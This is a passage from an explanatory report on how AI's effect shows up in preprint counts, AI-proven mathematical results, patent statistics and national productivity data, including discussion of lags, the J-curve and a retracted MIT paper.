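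The cap makes the count a less reliable measure, because an author who already submits two papers a month can't add to the total, however good the tools become. In the previous year, arXiv had also stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, and introduced a one-year ban for people who submit careless AI-written work. Submissions doubled despite these changes, which makes the growth in volume more impressive but doesn't make it better evidence of good research.

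### How much more do AI users publish?

The best estimate of AI's effect on individual scientists comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). They examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). To find AI-assisted papers, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and compared the words in the originals with those in the rewrites. They then flagged later abstracts that looked more like the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter from the month of that author's first flagged paper. They left out the core AI fields, so the rapid growth of AI research should not distort their result.

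Compared with similar authors who had no flagged papers, adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43.0% more on arXiv and about 89% more on the other two sites. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the gain ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from help with writing English, which language models could already provide in 2023.

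The larger gains are hard to explain by AI's help with writing alone. By the bottleneck formula, output can rise 89% only if AI speeds up work that takes at least 47% of the time spent on a paper, even if it makes that work instantaneous. Few scientists spend that much of a project on writing it up. So either AI was helping with much more than prose, or authors were putting less research into each paper, or something other than AI caused part of the gain.

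The method makes adoption seem to coincide with high output even if AI has no effect. It counts researchers as adopters only when their papers are flagged for AI text, so a biologist who uses ChatGPT every day but posts nothing never counts, and one who posts many papers in a year has more chances to be flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not present their estimates as causal. Researchers who edit AI text heavily are not flagged and end up in the comparison group, which would instead make the gain look smaller than it is.

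They also used later publication in a reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. These results show that polished prose is no longer the sign of care it used to be, which makes weak papers harder for arXiv's moderators to spot. They don't establish that the average paper got worse.

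Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report a far larger gap in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature later published. Among 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, they identified 310,957 that applied AI to biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science or geology. Scientists who used AI in this way published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

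That threefold gap is weak evidence about today's models, because the most common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which are older techniques for sorting data and recognising images. The gap is also between different people. A geneticist with a huge dataset is more likely to use machine learning and to publish often, whether or not the machine learning helps. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison can't remove every such difference.

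Hao and colleagues placed each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how much of the space a batch of papers covered. AI papers covered 4.63% less than other papers, and the scientists who cited them engaged 22% less with one another's work. They also found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data. Kusumegi and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since the AI adopters in their study were 11.9% more likely to cite books and cited slightly newer work. Both findings could be true, because a chatbot can help a chemist read more widely while a large dataset leads the same chemist to a crowded topic. If papers crowd together, doubling their number adds less than double the knowledge.

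### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. More recently, in *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT surveyed 637 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average. Someone who works 45 hours and saves 7 does work that would otherwise take 52, a speed uplift of about 1.16.

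Codreanu told Hall (2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*) that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. If the 7 hours saved don't already account for this checking, subtracting a quarter of them reduces the uplift to 1.12. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

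The survey's uplift of 1.12 to 1.16 in 2026 is much smaller than the 36% to 60% rise in papers that Kusumegi and colleagues measured with weaker models. One reason is that the survey covers the whole working week, while a paper count covers only the activity that AI helps most. Scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that they put most of the saved time back into research, which should raise the count further, but not enough to explain the gap.

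For many scientists, the extra research is piling up before the experimental stage. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. A laboratory that can test only ten ideas a month will still test ten if AI proposes more. Hall quotes James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist who builds automated laboratories, as saying that so far machines can mostly run only some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

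AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, is a good test of what counts of research output can detect, because there is little dispute that it works. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Yet Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which scientists determine protein structures by experiment had hardly changed. Judged by that rate alone, AlphaFold would seem to have achieved very little. But basic research shifted toward proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold, and research on them rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that did. Hill and Stein found no evidence yet that early-stage drug development had followed.

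Records of how scientists use chatbots help explain why paper counts respond so much more. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, not on the problems they considered hardest. A rising paper count thus reflects AI's help with the easier parts of research.

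### Two famous problems that AI solved in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had settled two well-known questions, one in mathematics and one in computer science. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) gives the dates and the arrangements for checking the results.

OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension by introducing a new auxiliary equation. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, is that waves can come to an extreme focus only briefly, so their focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than the worst case. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, and Stein's restriction conjecture. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready a day later.

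Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is correct, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they care about. Until recently, translating a major proof into Lean could take experts months or years. AI is now taking over that work too, and Quanta Magazine's weekly series on AI and mathematics, *Transformation* (2026), has followed the change.

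The computer-science result is a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods take fewer, but under ETH any method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ greater than zero. Hundreds of papers had assumed ETH to argue that other problems are hard. OpenAI's model found the refutation on 16 October, and it passed verification in Lean the next day.

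Also on 16 October, Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. A lucky run is an unlikely explanation when two companies' models reach the same result so close together.

People built the models and directed them at these problems, and they did much of the work after the proofs existed. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as raw research data and the outside experts as shepherds who organise groups to understand them. The experts for ETH include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, and Ryan Williams of MIT. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams wrote in an open letter that their involvement was not a certification, and that others needed to be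 able to reconstruct the result, question it and build on it. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

Neither result has had much visible effect on real-world output. OpenAI acknowledges that turning the 3-SAT algorithm into faster software will take a lot more research. Each proof adds one paper to a monthly total of about 40,000.

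### Tallies of solved problems

On 6 October, OpenAI also released mathematical results from an internal model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, and the model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), so people contributed little beyond the choice of problem.

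Even for this collection, the total depends on whether one counts results or papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of it, lists 37 groups of combinatorics results in 50 papers and 26 groups in logic, quantum computing and other fields in 65 papers, so there are nearly twice as many papers as groups. A tally also gives every entry the same weight. The entries include the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, and a result that five colours are not enough to paint the plane so that points one unit apart always differ, but also problems that few people had ever worked on. Only some of the results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others "could have issues".

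arXiv's figures would have missed the release almost entirely. OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, and all 722 together would have made up less than 2% of arXiv's submissions for September. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to submit them.

When the number of attempts is public, a tally can be turned into a success rate. If each group answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. OpenAI puts the computing for each result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. If that figure covers only the successful attempts and each failure took as much computing, the total is nearer 32 hours per result, about eleven times OpenAI's figure. That is still very little computing for a new theorem.

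Counts of solved problems also depend on which problems are considered open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, which has become a popular way to track AI progress in mathematics. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had found solutions that were already in the literature. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Searching old papers well is useful, but it is a different capability from proving something new. Many of the remaining problems have also had little attention, so solving one may not be hard.

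### Why one success can outweigh a doubling

The local smoothing proof would be just as good evidence if no other mathematician had ever used AI. Adoption, reviewers and demand affect counts of output, but not whether a proof passes Lean's checks. Specialists had failed to prove the conjecture since 1991, so a correct proof makes it very hard to argue that AI is weak at mathematics.

Such a result shows the least that the best model can do, and the model may be able to do far more that nobody has asked of it. But the result reflects the work of the model and its helpers together, so it matters how much the helpers did. If a mathematician supplies the central idea and a model fills in the details, the proof is much weaker evidence of the model's ability. Anthropic's statement that its 3-SAT algorithm had no human input is therefore an important part of the evidence, as is OpenAI's statement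 that most of its October results needed one prompt.

The floor is also a poor measure of reliability. Companies decide which problems to try and which successes to announce, and a reader who hears only of the successes can't tell a model that solves one problem in ten from one that solves one in a thousand. Both models would have the same floor, but only the first would be much use to a mathematician with a particular problem to solve. That mathematician would learn more from the 4,000 attempts than from the most famous proof.

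Hard results are also concentrated in fields where they are quick to check. A computer can verify a proof in minutes, so a model can try many approaches and discard the failures. Codreanu pointed out to Hall that checking a predicted protein function requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. A model could therefore be as good at biology as at mathematics and still have far fewer hard results in biology. It could also be much worse at biology, which readers could not tell from its results in mathematics.

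Hard results can also become public sooner than studies based on counts. OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH ten days after its model found it. Kusumegi and colleagues' paper appeared in December 2025 with data that ended in June 2024, eighteen months earlier. arXiv publishes its own monthly totals much sooner, but connecting them with AI takes a study of this kind. Companies can still hold a hard result back. OpenAI's third announcement of 26 October was a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei, exists as a mathematically rigorous theory. Its model had written the proof by 18 September and the formal version was complete on 16 October, but on the advice of a group of experts led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, OpenAI has not yet released the text.

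## Patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years after filing. In return, the owner must disclose how the invention works. An examiner must agree that it is new and not obvious, and the fees and legal work usually cost thousands of dollars. Patents should therefore be harder to mass-produce than arXiv preprints, whose number has doubled in two years, but they are a much slower indicator of AI capability.

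### From an invention to a statistic

Suppose a chemist starts using a model released in January 2026 and has a new battery coating ready by July. Her employer may not patent it. Many companies keep a manufacturing process secret if rivals can't work it out from the product, and some publish an idea to stop anyone else from patenting it. If the employer applies in July, the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) counts the application in the fiscal year ending 30 September. Outsiders normally can't read it until the office publishes it, 18 months after the first filing.

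Examination takes longer, with an average wait of 22 months for an examiner's first response in June 2026, according to the law firm Miller Johnson's *More Visibility Into Patent Timing at the USPTO* (2026). Examiners reject most applications at first, and the applicant then argues or amends the application. The USPTO forecasts 18.1 months to the first response and 25.5 months to the final outcome in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Submission* (2026). A company that wants protection abroad can file one international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) and choose individual countries later, usually within 30 months. The table applies these waits to the battery coating.

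| Stage | Months after filing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | 0 | July 2026 |
| Publication | 18 | January 2028 |
| Examiner's first response | 18 to 22 | January to May 2028 |
| Grant or refusal | about 25 | about September 2028 |
| Deadline for choosing foreign countries | 30 | January 2029 |
| Five years of citations after publication | 78 | January 2033 |

Even the first row can be delayed, because a company can file a provisional application, a cheap placeholder that nobody examines, up to 12 months before the full application. National totals also take time to compile. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, released its world total for 2025 in November 2026, so the total for 2026 should come out in late 2027.

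As of December 2026, the public can read very few of the patent applications filed since June 2025, so any effect of AI models released in 2026 could appear only in the total number of filings.

Patent applications and grants counted in the same year can also cover inventions of different ages. The USPTO's director, Squires (2026), testified that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, up 2%. The data firm IFI CLAIMS reported slightly fewer US patents granted in 2025 than in 2024. Applications can rise while grants fall because most of the inventors who received patents in 2025 had applied about two years earlier.

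### Why economists distrust raw counts

Zvi Griliches's 1990 survey, *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, reviewed the weaknesses of patent counts. One is that some firms patent more readily than others. A drug company patents almost every promising molecule because rivals could copy it, while a software company may rely on secrecy or on being first to market. If AI helped programmers far more than chemists, patent counts could miss most of the gain.

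The value of patents is also highly skewed. Griliches drew on records from European countries where owners had to pay regular fees to keep a patent in force. Owners let roughly half of their patents lapse within ten years and kept only about a tenth for the full term. A few patents are extremely valuable, so the number of patents can double while the total value of the inventions hardly changes.

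Patent counts also depend on the budgets of companies and of the patent office. Griliches found that companies that spend more on research hold more patents, though the link is weaker when one company's spending changes from year to year. An investment boom in AI could therefore raise patent filings even if AI helped nobody invent anything. American grants fell sharply in 1979 partly because the patent office lacked the money to print them.

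The office's workload is distorting the figures again. According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, the backlog of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026. The office did this by making examiners review more applications, cutting their training and expanding AI search tools. In April, USPTO (2026) announced that it was issuing first responses faster than new applications were arriving, for the first time in nearly a decade. Clearing the backlog could by itself raise the number of grants over the next two years. If AI contributes to such a rise, it may do so by helping examiners rather than inventors.

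Requests for continued examination, in which an applicant pays for further review after a rejection, have also risen sharply. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* attributes this partly to the office's effort to reduce its backlog. The office's broadest count of applications includes these requests. It expects 630,000 applications in fiscal 2027 by that count but classes only 494,000 as new, so a rise in the larger figure could reflect repeat requests rather than more invention.

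### The latest filing figures

Inventors worldwide filed a record 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, according to WIPO (2026). That was 6% more than in 2024, the fastest growth in nearly a decade but not far above the earlier trend. WIPO's *Patents highlights* shows that filings grew 1.9-fold between 2010 and 2024, or about 4.7% a year.

The rise also varies widely by country. Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) gives 1.9 million applications for applicants in China, 489,766 for those in the United States and 105,163 for those in India. India's figure rose by 37.5%, or about 28,700 applications, which was 13% of the world's increase. Indians and Americans had access to much the same AI models, so something else must explain most of the difference between 37.5% growth in Indian filings and 2% at the American office. One possible factor is that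 India's government cut patent fees for universities by 80% in 2021.

International patent applications, which owners file to protect their inventions abroad, have grown by an average of only 0.1% a year since 2020. Companies and individuals filed about 275,900 in 2025, 0.7% more than in 2024, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). But the European Patent Office received a record 201,974 applications, with the fastest growth in digital technologies (EPO, 2026).

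No AI effect is visible in these totals. Even if AI caused the whole 2% rise at the American office, and only a quarter of inventors used it, each user would be filing only 8% more. But fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025, before the better agents arrived, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The office forecasts another 2% rise for fiscal 2027, but this shows only that its planners did not expect a surge when they wrote the budget in April 2026.

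Inventions about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025, according to WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*. The count includes these inventions whether or not anyone used AI to make them, so it mainly shows where companies put their research money. The increase also illustrates the diffusion lag, because WIPO credits it to the wave of research that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, three years before the doubling.

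### Cheaper drafting or more invention

A rise in applications could come from cheaper drafting. Suppose a company has $1 million a year for patents and each application costs $10,000, including $6,000 for drafting, so it files 100 a year. If AI halves the drafting cost, each application costs $7,000 and the same budget pays for 142. The company can now afford to file ideas it used to leave out, even though it has invented nothing extra.

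Australia has the clearest sign of this so far. *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI and Continued Decline* (2026), from the blog Patentology, reports that full applications there fell by 0.4% to 30,327 in 2025, the third small decline in a row, while provisional applications surged. An earlier post, Patentology (2025), counted 2,563 self-filed provisional applications, nearly all from Australian residents. The number filed by patent attorneys had been fairly stable since 2022. If AI were mainly helping laboratories to invent more, attorneys should have filed more too, because companies with laboratories usually hire them. More likely, people with an idea and no attorney can now get a chatbot to write it up.

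These provisional applications lapse after 12 months unless the inventor files a full one. Australia's full applications for 2026 will show how many of the newcomers thought their ideas were worth the extra cost, although some may have filed abroad instead.

The Swedish and Norwegian patent offices have also seen more individuals file without professional help. *National offices report increases in national patent applications throughout Europe*, by the law firm EIP, discusses this trend together with AI, but also gives other reasons for the rise in national applications across Europe. Italy changed its law in 2023 to give universities, instead of professors, ownership of employees' inventions, and a European fund helps small companies pay for protection.

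How much of the drafting AI can do is less certain, because the published tests are old. In *Can Large Language Models Generate High-quality Patent Claims?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked patent experts to judge claims written by language models. Claims are the numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing. An independent claim stands alone, and dependent claims narrow it with further details. GPT-4 did best and wrote good first independent claims, but the models did markedly worse on dependent claims, and their drafts still needed comprehensive revision. General models also beat those built specially for patents. *PATENTWRITER* (2025) compared six models at writing abstracts, which is much easier and has little bearing on whether an examiner grants the patent. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so the 2024 result is best read as a minimum.

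Better drafting is valuable because a badly written claim can leave a good invention unprotected. But drafting takes skill with language and law, and counting applications doesn't distinguish that skill from the ability to invent.

### Why patents rarely reveal AI's part in an invention

Most countries accept only human inventors. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested this by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a warning light. American, British and European authorities refused the applications. The American appeals court for patents upheld the American refusal in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the British one in 2023. South Africa, which doesn't examine whether inventions are new, granted him a patent in 2021.

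People may still patent what they invent with AI's help. In February 2024 the USPTO required at least one person to have made a significant contribution to each claim. In November 2025 it withdrew that guidance and began to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. It now applies the ordinary test of whether a person formed a definite and complete idea of the invention.

If a chemist designs a coating and uses a model to predict its strength, she is clearly the inventor. If she asks the model for a better coating and it returns a formula she would never have thought of, her claim to be the inventor is much weaker. Her employer might then keep the formula secret or overstate her contribution in a patent application. Applicants don't normally have to disclose that they used AI, and doing so could invite a challenge over who the inventor was.

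Patent records therefore lack anything like Steam's disclosure form. Researchers can look for AI-written phrasing in published applications, but that would detect AI use in writing the application, not in making the invention. Under the rule, the case for a patent also gets weaker the more a model did alone, so the record may miss the inventions that would be the best evidence of capability.

### The Toner-Rodgers paper

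In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper that appeared to solve nearly all these problems, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He described an unnamed American company that had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for proposing new materials, with teams receiving it in random order. He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patent applications and produced 17% more product prototypes, and that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little.

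The Wall Street Journal and Nature soon covered the paper, and David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, two of MIT's best-known economists, praised it. Acemoglu's praise was more persuasive because he had left AI's effect on science out of his own forecast. Toner-Rodgers also submitted the paper to a leading economics journal.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with Autor and Acemoglu, who passed them on to MIT. After an internal review, the university announced on 16 May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It asked arXiv and the journal to withdraw the paper, and arXiv did so. MIT said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university but, citing student privacy, did not publish the review's findings. The paper's figures, including the 39% rise in patents,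 are no longer usable as evidence.

The case shows how much people wanted this kind of evidence. Economists had plenty of data on how fast people write with AI but very little on whether AI leads to more inventions. The paper reported a randomised study with a number for each step from idea to product. The gains looked plausible because they shrank along the way, as they do between lines of code and releases in Demirer and colleagues' data. Readers could not easily check the results because the company was unnamed, and even if it had been named, many of the patent applications would still have been unpublished. MIT's decision removes one piece of evidence that AI speeds up invention, but it is not evidence that AI has no such effect.

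### Grants, families and citations

Researchers can correct for weak applications by counting only those that pass a test of quality, the simplest being whether an examiner grants the patent. American grants fell from 324,064 in 2024 to 323,272 in 2025, according to IFI CLAIMS, and Patently-O's *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (2025) found that the share of applications that examiners allow had barely changed in two years. Because of the two-year wait, these figures are not evidence about current models. If AI is filling the queue with weak applications, the share allowed should start to fall in 2027 or 2028.

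The average wait for a first response to a patent application can mislead. It fell from 20.5 months in fiscal 2023 to 19.9 in fiscal 2024, according to USPTO's *Patent pendency goals*, before reaching 22 by June 2026. The office averages over applications it has recently answered, as USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* explains, so answering the oldest ones raises the average even while the backlog shrinks.

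Another test is whether the owner seeks protection in several countries. Each extra country adds fees, translations and lawyers, so a patent family (the applications for one invention) that spans several countries suggests the owner expects the invention to be profitable. Only about 9% of the generative-AI filings of 2025 covered two or more jurisdictions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026). This is partly because Chinese applicants mostly file at home. Another reason, according to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, is that many of these portfolios are young, and owners often add countries later. Counting countries too soon would therefore make new inventions look less valuable than old ones.

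The official data on this step are also slow to appear. WIPO's 2026 review of international applications has figures for entries into national offices only up to 2024, when they fell by 3.7% to 645,100. If the application for the battery coating entered foreign offices in January 2029, the statistics would include it in about 2031.

Citation counts take the longest to become available. Later patents cite earlier ones that they build on, and patents with many citations tend to be more valuable, but the coating would have no five-year total until 2033. AI may distort this measure too, because better search tools help examiners and applicants find more earlier patents to cite. Researchers usually adjust for such inflation by comparing each patent's citations with those of other patents from the same year and field.

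## Firms, revenue and national productivity: how long the effect takes to appear

A new AI model can speed up a programmer on the day it comes out. The effect on national productivity appears much later, because thousands of firms first have to change how they work, and most of those changes have little to do with the model.

### What a firm has to do first

An insurer that wants a model to settle claims for broken windscreens has to choose a supplier and agree a contract that protects customers' data. The model needs access to a claims system that may be thirty years old. Managers have to decide which claims still go to a person, and train staff to handle them. The insurer also has to check the model's decisions, because it is legally responsible for them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about claiming a bereavement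 discount. A better model makes the checking easier but does little to help with the contract or the old claims system.

Malo and colleagues list the costs for an organisation choosing between buying software and building it with agents. Besides writing the code, builders pay for testing, moving their data, hosting, maintenance and occasional failures. Suppose a subscription costs $60,000 over three years. A home-made replacement costs $40,000 to write, $15,000 to test, $10,000 to move the data and $25,000 to maintain, or $90,000 in all. An agent that halves the cost of writing brings the total down to $70,000, so the company renews its subscription. If the agent cuts that cost by 90%, the total falls to $54,000 and the company may switch. Purchasing statistics would therefore not show the smaller improvement.

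### Electric factories and the Solow paradox

Economists often cite the electric motor as an example of a technology that spread slowly. Power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners built upwards to keep the machines close to the engine. Many first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in a lighter and cheaper building, and repair one machine without stopping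 the others.

Getting the full benefit of electric motors usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would abandon a sound old one. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, agrees with David that the transition gained real momentum only after 1914–17, and puts its end in the 1940s. David calculated that the spread of electric motors explains about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. In 1905 the motors worked well, but judged by American productivity they would have seemed nearly useless.

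David was really writing about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, an observation that became known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth then rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, according to Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco think AI may be at a similar point to computers in the mid-1990s, in which case the boom would become clear only in retrospect. The comparison is suggestive, but it relies on a technology that eventually paid off, and people tend to forget the ones that never did.

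### The productivity J-curve

Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock proposed that the delay also occurs because early investment in a technology can lower measured productivity, even when the investment is worthwhile.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year, $10 million in total. One year it assigns ten of them to reorganise the business around AI. The other 90 produce $9 million, so measured output per employee falls by 10%. But the ten produced a better way of running the firm, which cost about $1 million and will be useful for years. If they had built an extension to the office instead, government statisticians would have counted it as output. Statisticians rarely count a new business process, so they include the ten employees' labour in the productivity figures but leave out what it produced.

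The next year all 100 employees are back at their usual work and produce $11.5 million. Measured productivity has risen 28% in one year, from $90,000 to $115,000 per employee, but the firm is only 15% more productive than it was at the start. Even 15% overstates the technology's contribution. If the new process has to earn back a fifth of its $1 million cost each year to be worth building, $200,000 of the extra $1.5 million is an ordinary return on an unrecorded investment.

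Measured productivity therefore dips and then rises steeply, roughly in the shape of a J. The two errors cancel once hidden investment and the stock of improvements it has built up grow at the same rate. Syverson reports that for earlier technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade and the cumulative error could reach double-digit percentages.

The weakness of the J-curve argument is that people can use it to excuse any disappointing number. According to Fortune (2026), Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation data early in 2026, and wrote that there might or might not be a J-curve effect. Evidence that firms are spending heavily on reorganisation and have so far gained little from it would support the argument.

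Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US Council of Economic Advisers, told Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, that some firms have hired many people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now. He thinks most firms have not really started, and perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. If that tenth became 20% more productive, another fifth became 5% less productive and the rest stayed the same, national productivity would rise by only 1%. A researcher interested in capability would learn much more from the successful tenth than from the national figure.

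### How fast is AI spreading?

The best-known case that AI will take decades to transform the economy is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through society as separate processes. Benchmarks measure progress in methods. Products spread only as fast as people and organisations change their habits, and laws change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine or criminal justice, organisations often still rely on simple statistical models that are decades old.

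The usual reply is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, notes that AI adoption has outpaced that of personal computers and the internet at comparable stages, and cites a St. Louis Fed survey in which 55% of Americans reported using AI by August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered a version of this argument by pointing out that buying a computer in the 1980s was a major expense, whereas trying a chatbot is free, so first use involves very different levels of commitment. They would rather compare hours of use.

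Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right on that point, since the adoption identity depends on how much of the work people do with AI. But their argument depends on frictions that AI may reduce. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, but a coding agent can connect a model to an old claims system or write training material for staff. A firm adopting AI also doesn't have to wait for a building to wear out. In software, where a programmer can adopt an agent in an afternoon, the diffusion lag has been short, and pushes to GitHub surged within about a year of Claude Code's preview. A hospital has more people to persuade and stricter rules to meet, so its lag may be closer to what they expect.

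### What firms report

Estimates of the share of firms that use AI depend heavily on the survey. Wells cites a Stanford figure of 78% of businesses in 2024. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, between November 2025 and January 2026, found 69%, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Adoption almost certainly did not fall between the two surveys, so the difference must come from their samples and questions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence for the Federal Reserve in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and concluded that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. These findings can all be true if firms answer yes when only one team uses a chatbot to summarise documents.

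In the four-country survey described in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the surveyed firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year.

American executives were more positive in a survey by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond, described in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). They reported gains, mostly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs, and expected larger ones in finance and highly skilled services. But they perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue. According to Fortune, the researchers think the extra output takes time to appear. Another possible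 explanation is that executives overestimate how much AI helps, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but repeating it in a year or two might, because the gap should close only if the gains were delayed.

McKinsey found that 32% of respondents' organisations had skipped buying software because they could build it. That figure covers purchases of any size, so a company that cancelled a $200 plug-in counts the same as one that replaced its accounting system. Malo and colleagues point out that the answers don't establish how much spending the new tools displaced or whether the tools are reliable. Over the same period, purchased software gained share in American investment. Coding agents have evidently changed some buying decisions, but the national accounts don't yet show a loss of sales for software companies as a group.

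### American productivity since 2019

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labour productivity as output per hour worked. The table shows its growth in the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three-quarters of American GDP. Figures for single quarters are annualised.

| Period | Productivity growth a year |
|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.1% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |
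| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

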